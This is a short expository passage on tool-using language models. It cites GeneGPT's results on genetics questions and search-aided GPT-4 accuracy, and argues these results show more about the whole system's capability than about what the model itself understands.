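Tools make a larger difference. The model writes a request in an agreed format, another program runs a search or a calculation, and the result becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next tokens. The model is still predicting, but some of its predictions now work as actions. Lin's main example is GeneGPT, which let OpenAI's Codex model consult genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but Lin also cites a comparison using a single model, in which search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33–49%.

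These results count against using the training objective to predict what a whole system can do. They are much weaker evidence about what the model understands, because a database can supply a fact that the model never learned. The model's own contribution is its choice of requests and its use of the replies, which researchers can test separately by giving different models the same tools and questions.
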